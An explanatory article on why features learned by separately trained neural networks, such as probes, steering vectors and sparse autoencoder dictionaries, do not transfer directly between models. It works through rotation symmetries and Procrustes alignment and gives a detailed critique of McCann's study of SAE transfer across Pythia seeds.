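# Do separately trained neural networks share a coordinate system? Why learned features do not transfer directly between models

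## What does it mean for two networks to share a coordinate system?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Two networks share a coordinate system at a given layer if the same position in that list, or more generally the same direction in the space of such lists, has the same meaning in both. Networks that start from different random weights usually don't share one, even when they have the same architecture, learn from the same data and do the task equally well. This matters because researchers keep finding useful directions inside particular networks, such as one that tracks whether a statement is true, and would like to use them in other networks without having to find them again.

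### Activations, axes and features

The numbers a layer produces for one input form its activation vector, also called the representation of that input. A layer with 512 units gives 512 numbers, so the vector is a point in a space with 512 axes. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stack the vectors for many inputs into a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, much of this work concerns the residual stream, a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) to which every block of the network adds its output.

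A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. This definition is loose, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a better one is hard to find. They consider defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit. They lean towards the last definition but don't insist on it. They are more definite that each feature has a direction in activation space. When several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁ and W₂ are the features' directions. The familiar evidence is that, in word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

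A feature's direction need not be one of the axes. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which sets the axes apart from other directions and may encourage features to line up with units. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, and give the residual stream as an example of a space without one. A layer can also hold more features than it has axes by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular (superposition). Some features can't be represented by a single direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the example of days and months, which language models can lay out in a circle.

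Two surveyors who map the same town, one with north at the top of the sheet and the other with east, record different coordinates for the church but agree on its distance from the station. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis, makes the same distinction for networks. Distances, angles and clusters belong to the intrinsic geometry of a representation, while the absolute coordinate values and the orientation of the axes are extrinsic. Separately trained networks can have very similar intrinsic geometry even when their coordinate values and axes are completely different.

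### Digits at different angles

The simplest demonstration uses an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses the input into a narrow layer and whose decoder rebuilds the input from that layer. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained one several times from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The narrow layer had only two units, so plotting each image as a point on a plane shows the whole representation. The plots look like rotated copies of one another. The distances between images are about the same in every run, but the coordinates differ. The researchers credit Christopher Olah with first noticing this, in a 2015 blog post.

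Two dimensions could be a special case, so Moschella and colleagues repeated the exercise with a wider code, which they plotted using principal component analysis, a method that projects points onto the directions where they vary most. The plots looked alike when the projection was fitted separately to each run, but not when a projection fitted to one run was applied to the others. The codes from different runs therefore have similar shapes but different orientations. This evidence comes from plots of small models, and the paper says only that the shapes nearly match. Its method then assumes that retraining preserves the angles between codes.

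The cost of the mismatch is easier to put in numbers. With codes of 500 numbers, an autoencoder rebuilt MNIST digits with a mean squared error of 0.66. When Moschella and colleagues connected the encoder of one run to the decoder of another, the error rose to 97.79. The codes still contained the digits, since each run's own decoder could recover them. (Their remedy describes every input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, which sidesteps the coordinates.)

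### Four inputs and three runs

A smaller case allows exact arithmetic. Suppose a layer has two units and represents two features. Inputs 1 and 2 are opposites in feature one, and inputs 3 and 4 are opposites in feature two. Three training runs give these activations:

| Input | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (feature one, positive) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 2 (feature one, negative) | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
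| 3 (feature two, positive) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| 4 (feature two, negative) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |

Run B is run A rotated by 90 degrees, so the distance between any two inputs is the same in both. In A, a detector that reads the first coordinate returns 2, −2, 0 and 0, so it detects feature one but not feature two. In B, the same detector returns 0, 0, −1 and 1. It now detects feature two, with the sign reversed, and no longer responds to feature one. Run B has lost no information, because its second coordinate carries feature one.

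A 90-degree rotation is a special case because each unit of B still corresponds to one unit of A, apart from a sign. After a 45-degree rotation, the first coordinate would mix both features, with values of about 1.4, −1.4, −0.7 and 0.7, and no unit in one run would have a counterpart in the other.

Run C has the same rotation and also a stretch that triples feature two. Inputs 1 and 2 are 4 apart in both A and C, but the distance between inputs 3 and 4 grows from 2 in A to 6 in C. Inputs 3 and 4 therefore go from being the closer pair to being the more distant one, a change that no rotation can produce.

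### The parts people want to reuse

The detector in the example is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. A linear probe consists of a direction w and scores an activation vector h by the dot product w·h. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Building such a probe requires labelled examples and training on one model's activations. If the probe's direction kept its meaning in the next model, much of that work would carry over.

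A steering vector changes a model's behaviour, whereas a probe only reads its activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes the usual method, which takes the mean activation over texts that have some property, subtracts the mean over texts that lack it, and adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs. For feature one, the difference is (2, 0) − (−2, 0) = (4, 0) in run A, but (0, 4) in run B. Adding (4, 0) to B's activations pushes them towards input 4 and so changes feature two instead of feature one.

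A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that supplies many features at once. It takes the activation vector h as input. Its encoder computes f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that f is much longer than h and that training balances accurate reconstruction against sparsity, so only a few entries of f are active for any one input. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and together the columns form a dictionary of candidate features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not recovery of a particular structure in the network, so the features remain candidates.

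The standard score for a reconstruction is explained variance (EV), which is one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Suppose a small SAE has two dictionary entries, one for the positive half of the first axis and one for the negative half. On run A, it reconstructs inputs 1 and 2 exactly and returns (0, 0) for the others. The squared error is 2 out of a total of 10, so EV is 0.8. On run B, the same SAE scores 0.2. EV can also be negative. Using A's activations unchanged as a guess at B's would give a squared error of 20 against a total of 10, so EV would be −1. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports negative scores for SAEs moved between training runs.

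### A ladder of maps

How much of a part is preserved when it is moved from one network to another depends on the kind of map that relates their two spaces. The kind of map in each row below includes the one above it as a special case.

| Map | What it does to the space | What it preserves | What reuse takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | Everything | Use the part as it is |
| Permutation | Relabels the axes | The meaning of single units, distances, angles | Reorder the part's coordinates |
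| Rotation | Turns or mirrors it | Distances and angles | Multiply by one orthogonal matrix |
| Affine map | Turns, stretches, shears and shifts it | Straight lines and the dimension of subspaces | Fit a general matrix and a shift; probes and steering vectors follow different rules |
| Nonlinear map | Bends it | No straight line, in general | Pass whole activation vectors through the map |

"Rotation" here includes reflections, as is common in this literature. Permutation is the strictest relation on the list that allows any difference. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) calls it the most stringent notion of similarity because it requires units to match one to one. If two runs differ only by a permutation, a finding about an individual unit in one carries over to a unit in the other. If they differ by a general rotation, findings carry over for directions but not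 for individual units.

Researchers disagree about which transformations two representations can differ by and still count as the same. Klabunde and colleagues recount one argument for accepting any invertible linear map, which is that the next layer could undo such a map without changing what the network computes. The objection is that this standard can be far too permissive. When a layer has more units than there are inputs in the comparison, every pair of full-rank representations counts as the same, including pairs with nothing in common. Fitting an affine map to move a probe between networks carries the same risk. With few inputs and many units, the map can match the points it was fitted on and be useless on new ones.

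Affine maps change steering vectors and probes by different rules. Write activations as rows, so that a point h in run A goes to hM + t in the other run, where M is a matrix and t a shift. A steering vector v is a difference between two points, so the shift cancels and v becomes vM. To give the same score as before, a probe w must become M⁻¹w, with an adjustment to any constant term. Yao and colleagues conclude that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object, although both are lists of numbers of the same length. For a rotation, the two rules give the same vector, so the distinction disappears.

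Run C shows that steering vectors and probes transfer differently. The map from A to C has a matrix M with rows (0, 1) and (−3, 0). Take the vector (1, 1) in run A, which can serve as a probe for the sum of the two features or as a push towards both. In C it becomes (−3, 1) as a steering vector and (−1/3, 1) as a probe, and these point 53 degrees apart. Using the steering rule for the probe would produce a detector that gives feature two nine times its proper weight. When the two models have layers of different widths, M is not square and has no inverse; Sadeghi and Becker fit a second map in the opposite direction and use its transpose to carry the probe.

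An SAE's encoder reads from the activations, so it follows the probe's rule, and its decoder writes to them, so it follows the steering vector's. With both adjustments, the codes f do not change. The reconstruction error, however, stretches along with the space, as Yao and colleagues also show. The miniature SAE had an EV of 0.8 on run A. After the exact map carries it to run C, it still captures feature one perfectly, but its EV is 8/26, or 0.31, because the feature it leaves out now accounts for most of the variance. An SAE trained on C with the same dictionary size would have learned feature two instead.

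If a nonlinear map relates the activations of two networks, a direction in one has no fixed counterpart in the other. The same step from two different starting points in the first network can correspond to two different steps in the second, so no single vector in the second can replace a steering vector from the first at every starting point.

### Fitting a rotation

If a rotation relates two runs, we can find it from their activations alone. Let A and B be the activation matrices of the two runs for the same inputs in the same order, each centred by subtracting its mean row. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖AR − B‖, where the bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Because R is orthogonal, it does not stretch or shrink the activations. Peter Schönemann published the general solution to this problem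 in 1966.

To find the rotation R that minimizes ‖AR − B‖², we first expand the square. Rotations preserve lengths, so it equals ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so we need to maximize tr(RᵀAᵀB). We then compute the singular value decomposition AᵀB = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace now equals tr(ZS), where Z = VᵀRᵀU. Because Z is also orthogonal, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, so the trace is largest when Z is the identity, which gives R = UVᵀ.

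Runs A and B are already centred, and AᵀB has rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0). In its singular value decomposition USVᵀ, U is the identity, S has 8 and 2 on its diagonal, and Vᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). So R also has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the 90-degree rotation, and AR equals B exactly. The probe (1, 0) from run A becomes (0, 1), which detects feature one in run B.

The procedure returns the same rotation for run C, because AᵀC has the same form with 6 in place of 2. The fit is imperfect this time because the rotated points match run B's, which are two units away from run C's for inputs 3 and 4. The rotation explains 18/26 of the variance, or 0.69, while an affine map would explain all of it.

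The choice of inputs also matters. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) uses a Procrustes fit to move one network's final classifier into another, and points out that the data determine the rotation only within the subspace spanned by the sampled activations. With only inputs 1 and 2, the fit would still map A's first axis to B's second, but it could not determine whether to keep or reverse the sign of feature two.

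Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied the method to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained with different random seeds on CIFAR-100 photographs. For each coordinate of the layer before the output, they estimated reliability, the share of the differences between images that would reappear after retraining with a new seed. Without alignment, reliability was 0.003, so a coordinate in one run predicted almost nothing about the same coordinate in another. After they fitted Procrustes rotations on half of the test images, reliability on the other half was 0.813. Because they measured it on separate images, the rotations could not have reached this figure by merely memorising the points they were fitted on. The remaining gap below 1 could come from training noise or from a difference that no rotation removes, like the stretch in run C.

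## What happens when a feature is moved to another training run unchanged?

A feature moved unchanged to another training run usually stops working. The MNIST decoder could not rebuild digits from another run's codes, and sparse autoencoders and activation vectors fail in much the same way when researchers move them between language models without a correction. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the most detailed study of the problem, independent researcher McCann argues that separately trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation. The measurements show the failure clearly, and the explanation is plausible, but several of the numbers behind it support less than McCann concludes.

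### Brackets and Pythia

McCann studied models of two sizes. The smaller is a transformer with 104,448 parameters, two layers and a residual stream of width 64. Its inputs are strings of three kinds of bracket, and at each position it outputs the current token, the number of brackets still open (capped at eight) and whether the string has been valid so far. McCann trained five seeds of this model with the same input and output weights, taken from the first seed and frozen while training the other four. Another five seeds share no weights. The larger is Pythia-70m, a public language model with 71 million parameters, six layers and a residual stream of width 512. It comes in nine separately trained versions.

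At several sites along the residual stream, McCann trained an SAE on one run and applied it to other runs' activations for the same inputs. Each SAE has eight features per axis, or 512 for the small model and 4,096 for Pythia. McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation R from one batch of activations, rotated the other run's activations and applied the same SAE again. The table gives the results and two comparisons between checkpoints (saved states of a single run at different training steps). The distance ‖R − I‖ measures how far R is from the identity.

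| Comparison | EV, SAE unchanged | EV after rotation | ‖R − I‖ | Expected for a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, shared input and output weights | Below 0 at every internal site | 0.976 to 0.990 | 9.4 to 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Small model, nothing shared | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 10.8 to 11.25 | 11.3 |
| Pythia-70m, different seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 31.99 on average | 32.0 |
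| Small model, steps 30,000 and 58,000 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.98 to 0.999 | 2.9 to 10.4 | 11.3 |
| Pythia-70m, steps 3,000 and 143,000, one layer | −0.86 | 0.73 | 16.81 | 32.0 |

On Pythia, the average score for an unchanged SAE is negative at every site from the output of the third block onwards. Larger dictionaries lower the score further in the small model, where SAEs with 32 features per axis average −6.56 at one site. The exception is the small model's input site, where the shared weights make the activations identical and the SAE transfers perfectly.

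When a reconstruction is unrelated to the true activations, its variance adds to the error, and EV is roughly minus the ratio of the reconstruction's variance to the true variance. A score of −2.11 is therefore consistent with an SAE whose output is unrelated to the activations and has about twice their variance. A difference between the two runs' means also lowers the score. McCann centred the activations before fitting the rotation, so if the unrotated test left each run's mean in place, part of the recovery comes from removing the difference in means.

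### High scores from noise

The recovery after rotation is weaker evidence than it seems that the two runs contain the same features. In one of McCann's own controls, the SAE gets an EV of 0.94 to 0.98 on random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the small model's activations. McCann cites this to show how badly the unchanged SAE does on another run. But the noise has no features, and it scores nearly as well as the rotated activations. A high EV mostly shows that the vectors vary along the right directions by the right amounts.

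The four-input example from the previous section shows how this can happen. Run B is run A rotated by 90 degrees. Suppose someone rotates B another 90 degrees in the same direction instead of rotating it back. Input 1 then lands on (−2, 0), where input 2 was in run A, and input 2 lands on (2, 0). The miniature SAE still scores 0.8, as it did on run A, but its entry for the positive half of feature one now responds to the negative half.

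A better test is whether a feature responds to the same tokens in both runs. McCann passed one batch of text through a single SAE twice, once with the source run's activations and once with another run's, and correlated each feature's strength across tokens. On Pythia, the average correlation ranges across sites from 0.01 to 0.07 without rotation and from 0.25 to 0.44 with it. Matching covariances alone would leave these correlations near zero, so the rotation recovers some shared content. But even a correlation of 0.44 means that a feature's strength in one run accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the other. Depending on the site, between 15% and 51% of features reach a correlation above 0.5.

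In the small model, the correlation rises from 0.03–0.51 to 0.27–0.74, compared with at least 0.96 when the SAE stays on its own run. McCann interprets the shortfall as a small difference, concentrated near the output, that no rotation can remove. The difference doesn't look small, because most features at many sites still fail to fire on the same tokens even though reconstruction is almost perfect. Thresholds could explain some of the shortfall. An SAE feature is inactive until its input passes a certain level, so a slight error in the rotated vector can switch the feature on or off while hardly changing the reconstruction.

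McCann used the first seed of the small model to predict how much replacing each of ten components with its average output would raise the loss in the other seeds. Before the comparison, McCann searched the architecture's symmetries, including rotations of the residual stream, to bring the weights as close together as possible. In three of four pairs the outputs then agreed to within the threshold set in advance, but the predicted and measured effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69. The weights never came close to matching. The runs behave alike, and a rotation relates much of their activity, but that doesn't make their internal workings interchangeable.

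### A decoder match that is too good

Researchers often compare two SAEs by pairing each decoder column with its closest counterpart and computing the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. McCann used this method to compare different Pythia seeds without any alignment. At least 99% of features at intermediate layers had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the cosine between closest counterparts averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders match across runs while the encoders read from a rotated frame, and that earlier studies of universality measured only the decoder, the half of the SAE that transfers.

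This is hard to explain by a random rotation. A rotation turns an SAE's encoder and decoder together, so one can't match while the other doesn't. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√512, or 0.044, and the best of 4,096 random candidates would reach about 0.16. If the second run's features were randomly rotated copies of the first run's, unaligned decoders should match at a cosine of around 0.16, and practically no feature would pass 0.5.

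The match is also closer than other researchers have found between SAEs on a single model, where there is no rotation to undo. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the SAE's random seed, and found that 30% of the features were shared. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), a single column from one SAE could replace a column of another in only 20% of cases. These studies use different criteria for a match, and the type of SAE may matter. In a blog post, the research group EleutherAI mentions earlier work in which SAEs with ReLU units and an L1 penalty (which grows with the total size of the activations) were quite stable across seeds. McCann used SAEs of this type, but stability within one model does not explain a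 match between models whose coordinates differ by a random rotation.

A shared starting point for the SAEs would explain the match. If every SAE began with the same random decoder columns and training moved them only a little, the columns would match across SAEs, regardless of which models they were trained on. The Pythia SAEs had little data to learn from, since McCann used 65,536 tokens for training and evaluation, or 16 per feature. Good reconstruction would not rule this out, because 4,096 random directions are more than enough to span 512 dimensions and the encoder can learn to combine them. But McCann doesn't describe how the SAEs were initialised, so this is a conjecture. Comparing the trained columns with their initial values, or repeating the experiment with a different initialisation seed for each SAE, would test it.

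If the cosines come from a common initialisation, they don't show that two models can have matching decoders and mismatched encoders. They are also weak evidence about SAEs in other studies, which weakens the criticism of earlier work. The failure of the unchanged SAE doesn't depend on the cosines.

### How random is the rotation?

In the LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann claims that a rotation helps and, more strongly, that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from Haar-random ones, which are drawn uniformly from all rotations of the space. Something like this would be unsurprising in a residual stream, where random starting weights favour no particular direction. McCann singles out the stronger claim as one that readers should check.

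The first piece of evidence is that the fitted rotations are about as far from the identity as random rotations would be. Expanding the square gives ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R), where d is the width of the residual stream and tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. A Haar-random rotation has a trace close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1, so its distance from the identity should be close to √(2d). For Pythia this is √1024, or 32.00. The fitted rotations average 31.99, and the middle 80% of them lie between 31.94 and 32.03.

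If ten directions stayed exactly in place and the other 502 were random, the distance would be about √1004, or 31.69, well outside the observed range. So no sizeable group of directions keeps its place from one Pythia seed to the next, unless others reverse and cancel its effect on the distance. The rotation could still be orderly, because the distance depends only on the trace. For example, moving every axis to the position of the next one, and the last to the first, also gives a distance of exactly 32.

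McCann therefore also looked at the eigenvalues of R. The eigenvalues of a rotation lie on the unit circle, and their angles describe how far the rotation turns different planes in the space. McCann pooled the 28,672 eigenvalues of 56 fitted rotations and compared their angles with 5,120 from simulated Haar-random rotations, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.0027 and the p-value 1.000. Testing each rotation separately also gave p-values of about 1.000.

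These p-values are weaker evidence than they look. If the test's assumptions held and the rotations were random, the p-values would be spread between 0 and 1 rather than clustered near 1. The test assumes independent observations, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another, so they are spaced more evenly than independent points. With samples this large, independent points would typically show a gap of about 0.013, five times the one observed. The result is consistent with Haar-random rotations, but a test that returns 1.000 every time has little power to detect departures from them.

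Eigenvalues also don't show which directions a rotation turns. The orderly shift of axes has eigenvalues spaced evenly around the circle, so it would pass the same test. McCann rules out this alternative by searching for the permutation nearest to each R, which is 29.6 away, no nearer than expected for a random matrix. But many other structured rotations would pass all three checks.

The Procrustes fit adds another difficulty because, as with the fit on inputs 1 and 2 alone, the data don't determine the rotation in directions where the activations don't vary. Where the activations vary only slightly, noise determines the rotation, so it looks random. These directions barely affect EV, but the distance and the eigenvalues weight all 512 directions equally.

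Most of the drift that McCann reports at the input of the small model is probably an artefact of fitting directions that carry no data. Between two checkpoints of the same run, the fitted rotation at the input was 10.4 from the identity, not far below the 11.3 expected for a random rotation. McCann takes this to mean that the coordinates drift most at the input. But the unchanged SAE scored at least 0.90 at every site, which it could hardly do if the coordinates had turned that far. An input activation in this model is the sum of one of nine meaningful token vectors and a six-dimensional position code, so it can vary in at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. If those 15 had stayed exactly where they were and the fit were random in the other 49, the distance would still be √98, or about 9.9.

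The same could be true of much of each Pythia rotation, although the distance of 31.99 shows that the rotations don't simply leave the highest-variance directions unchanged. Fitting R twice, on separate halves of the data, would show which parts the activations determine, since the arbitrary parts would change between fits. A test restricted to the directions the activations determine would give better evidence about whether separate runs end up with random coordinates. Whether R is Haar-random makes no difference to moving an SAE, as long as R is far from the identity.

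### Steering the wrong way

Steering vectors gave mixed results. In the small models with shared output weights, McCann built three vectors on the first training run and added them unchanged to the other four at different strengths. A vector for the number of open brackets worked almost as well on the other runs as on its own, and at one strength it had 1.02 times the effect. The shared output weights fix this vector's direction, because every run must write the number of open brackets where the same weights can read it. A vector for suppressing the "invalid" signal needed about four times the strength on the other runs. The third vector, meant to amplify the signal for closing brackets, cut accuracy on the other runs by 18 percentage points at a strength that had no effect on its own run.

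McCann reports that on Pythia, where the seeds share no weights, every vector shows the third pattern, which the paper calls "inverted" transfer. The foreign vectors changed the model's predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they did in their own run, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. Each vector came from 20 sentences for each side of a contrast, such as positive and negative sentiment or large and small numbers, and McCann added it at layer 3.

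That is a larger disturbance, but the divergence doesn't measure its direction. A sentiment vector that made another model's text more negative instead of more positive would be inverted in the ordinary sense, but the divergence can't distinguish this from a vector that makes the predictions worse in some unrelated way. The LessWrong post goes further and describes vectors that steer "the opposite way across seeds", but it cites the bracket result, in which the vector had zero effect in its original model, so there was no effect to reverse.

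A vector moved unchanged into a randomly rotated space is nearly perpendicular to the direction it should have, with a cosine of around 0.04 in magnitude, equally likely to be positive or negative. It should therefore have almost no consistent effect on the intended property, though it may disturb other things, so a random rotation doesn't predict inversion either. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much disturbance to expect from any vector from outside the model, but McCann doesn't report this control.

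If the rotation account is right, rotating the steering vector with R before adding it should make it work in the other model. The paper's abstract says that a Procrustes fit transfers steering vectors, but the paper contains no experiment that steers with a rotated vector. It treats the failure of the unrotated vectors as qualitative confirmation, and the LessWrong post predicts that rotated ones will work.

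### Capitals in six languages

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) come closest to an independent test in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They compared language models each trained on a single language, so the models differ in training data, vocabulary and starting weights. The models in the main experiments have 125 million parameters and identical architectures.

For each pair of languages, the researchers fitted a Procrustes rotation on translated sentences, keeping a fifth of the sentences for testing. For each test sentence, they took one model's vector and found the closest vector in the other model, which should belong to the sentence's translation. This matched the right sentence 0.2% of the time with unrotated vectors from the final layer and 88.7% of the time with rotated ones.

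They also tested whether the second model could use the rotated vectors. The researchers gave the English model a sentence such as "The capital of France is" and copied its activations at the country's name. A German model then processed the same sentence about a different country, and they replaced its activations at the country's name with the copied ones over a range of layers. They counted the transfer as a success if the capital of the English model's country became more probable. They tested 870 combinations of countries for each of five target languages.

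| Activations inserted into the target model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Its own activations for the other country | 76% to 98% |
| English activations, rotated | 66% to 85% |
| Gaussian noise with the English model's mean and covariance | About 50% |
| English activations, unrotated | Below 50% |

The noise control makes this much stronger evidence than a recovered EV, because noise that would get a good SAE reconstruction score produces the correct capital no more often than chance. The researchers had also fitted the rotation to representations of whole sentences, and they used it here, without refitting, on a different kind of text and at a different position.

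The unrotated activations did worse than the noise, which resembles the "inverted" steering. Zhou and colleagues suggest that they act as a coherent signal that points the wrong way in the target model. But a random rotation wouldn't specifically point the signal away from the right answer, so the result needs another explanation. Part of it may be selection, because the researchers report, for each language, the starting layer that best separated the rotated activations from the controls. This could exaggerate how far below chance the unrotated ones fall, though it can't account for the whole gap. The experiment also replaces activations instead of adding a steering vector to them, so it supports rotated steering only indirectly.

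### Drift within one run

Parts can also stop working on the model they came from if training continues. McCann compared a Pythia checkpoint from step 3,000, about 2% of the way through training, with the final one at step 143,000. An SAE moved between them scored −0.86, compared with 0.907 on its own checkpoint.

McCann describes the fitted rotation's distance of 16.81 as about half of the range that separates different seeds, which understates the difference between the two cases. The distance formula gives an average diagonal entry of R of 0.72 here, compared with 0.0006 between seeds. On average, an axis of the early checkpoint keeps most of its direction to the end of training, whereas between seeds it keeps practically none. The rotation also works less well here, bringing EV to only 0.73, lower than at any site in the comparisons between fully trained seeds. This is probably because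 the model was still learning features at step 3,000 that no rotation could supply. The result comes from one layer of one run, and McCann calls it the most dubious part of the work.

Coordinates can be much steadier late in training. In the small model, an SAE kept an EV of at least 0.90 over the second half of a run with no correction. Coordinates are similarly steady when developers fine-tune a finished language model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests one fixed SAE throughout this process and finds that the share of variance it fails to capture rises only from 0.521 to 0.539. The set of active features changes more. Its overlap with the original set (the number of features in both, divided by the number in either) falls steadily from 1 to 0.716. Since the SAE always activates 32 features, this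 means about five are replaced. The largest changes occur near the output, where the maximum feature drift is 0.060, compared with 0.013 in the early and middle layers.

Drift complicates research on how features develop, because a feature that seems to vanish may only have moved. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, applied fixed SAEs to image classifiers at many stages of training. They warn that a low score can mean that the network has lost a feature or that the feature has rotated or split into several. To reduce the risk of confusing these cases, they also train a new SAE at each stage, find the feature that best matches the old one's pattern of activity across images, and keep the higher of the two scores. By this measure, features settle earlier and more firmly in deeper layers than in shallow ones. *Crosscoding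 Through Time* (2025) instead trains a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one set of features for several checkpoints at once and allows each feature to have a different direction at each checkpoint.

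## Why do separate training runs end up in different coordinates?

A network's task usually doesn't determine the coordinates of its hidden layers. If one layer rotates its activations and the next layer reverses the rotation, the network has different weights but computes the same function. When neither the random starting weights nor the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) favours an orientation, the orientation is random, and two runs almost never end up with the same one. This explanation doesn't apply fully to every layer or optimiser. Some layers can't rotate freely, and Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, isn't neutral between orientations.

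### Rotations that leave the output alone

The simplest case is a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinearity. It turns an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. For any orthogonal matrix O,

W₂W₁x = (W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x.

The network on the right has hidden activations Oh instead of h, but its output is the same for every input, so the two networks perform equally well on any measure. Any other invertible matrix would cancel in the same way. If the runs in the four-input example came from linear networks, runs B and C could both be run A with its hidden activations multiplied by an invertible matrix.

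A nonlinearity σ between the two matrices reduces this freedom. The next layer can undo a change A only if some matrix B satisfies σ(Ah) = Bσ(h) for every h. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices A meet this condition for common nonlinearities that act on each unit separately.

| Nonlinearity | Changes the next layer can undo |
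|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Permutations combined with positive rescaling of units |
| GELU, sigmoid | Permutations only |
| Gaussian bump | Permutations combined with sign flips |

The next layer can't undo a rotation applied before ReLU, because the rotation moves values across zero. In run A, input 3 has activations (0, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. In run B, its activations are (−1, 0), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Input 2, at (0, −2) in run B, also becomes (0, 0), so the next layer gives the same output for both inputs, whatever its weights. Positive rescaling can be undone because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) when c is positive. For example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

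Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a five-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed the weights entering one layer, using either a random permutation with rescaling or a random rotation. They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The rotation reduced accuracy significantly more than the permutation with rescaling, which the later layers could undo.

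### Turning the residual stream

Transformers have nonlinearities too, but these act inside the blocks, on numbers that each block computes from the residual stream. The stream itself goes through only addition, matrix multiplication and normalisation. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT*, a paper on shrinking language models, that this makes it possible to rotate the whole stream without changing the model's output.

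Write the stream as a matrix X with one row per token, and suppose the normalisation is RMSNorm, which divides each row by its length, up to a constant. Multiplying the embedding matrix, which supplies the stream's starting values, by an orthogonal matrix Q changes the stream from X to XQ. This doesn't change the length of any row, so RMSNorm(XQ) = RMSNorm(X)Q. Each block reads the stream through an input matrix W_in. Replacing W_in with QᵀW_in gives RMSNorm(X)QQᵀW_in = RMSNorm(X)W_in, so the nonlinearity inside the block receives the same numbers as before. Replacing the block's output matrix W_out with W_outQ makes the block add ZQ instead of Z, so the stream becomes (X + Z)Q. The same replacements work in every block, and replacing the final output matrix W_head with QᵀW_head recovers the original predictions.

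Every block adds to the same stream, so if two runs differed only by this symmetry, the rotation fitted at one layer would also work at every other layer. McCann didn't compare the rotations fitted at different sites, but the small models' weights didn't match under any rotation of the stream that McCann tried, so those runs are not rotated copies of one another. The symmetry explains why their orientations are arbitrary, but not why their activations look alike after a rotation aligns them.

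Most versions of RMSNorm also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, and a rotation doesn't commute with unequal gains. In a trained network, multiplying the gains into the next W_in removes them without changing the function. LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues move the mean subtraction into the embedding and W_out, and the gains into W_in. This produces an RMSNorm network with the same outputs, whose stream can be rotated freely.

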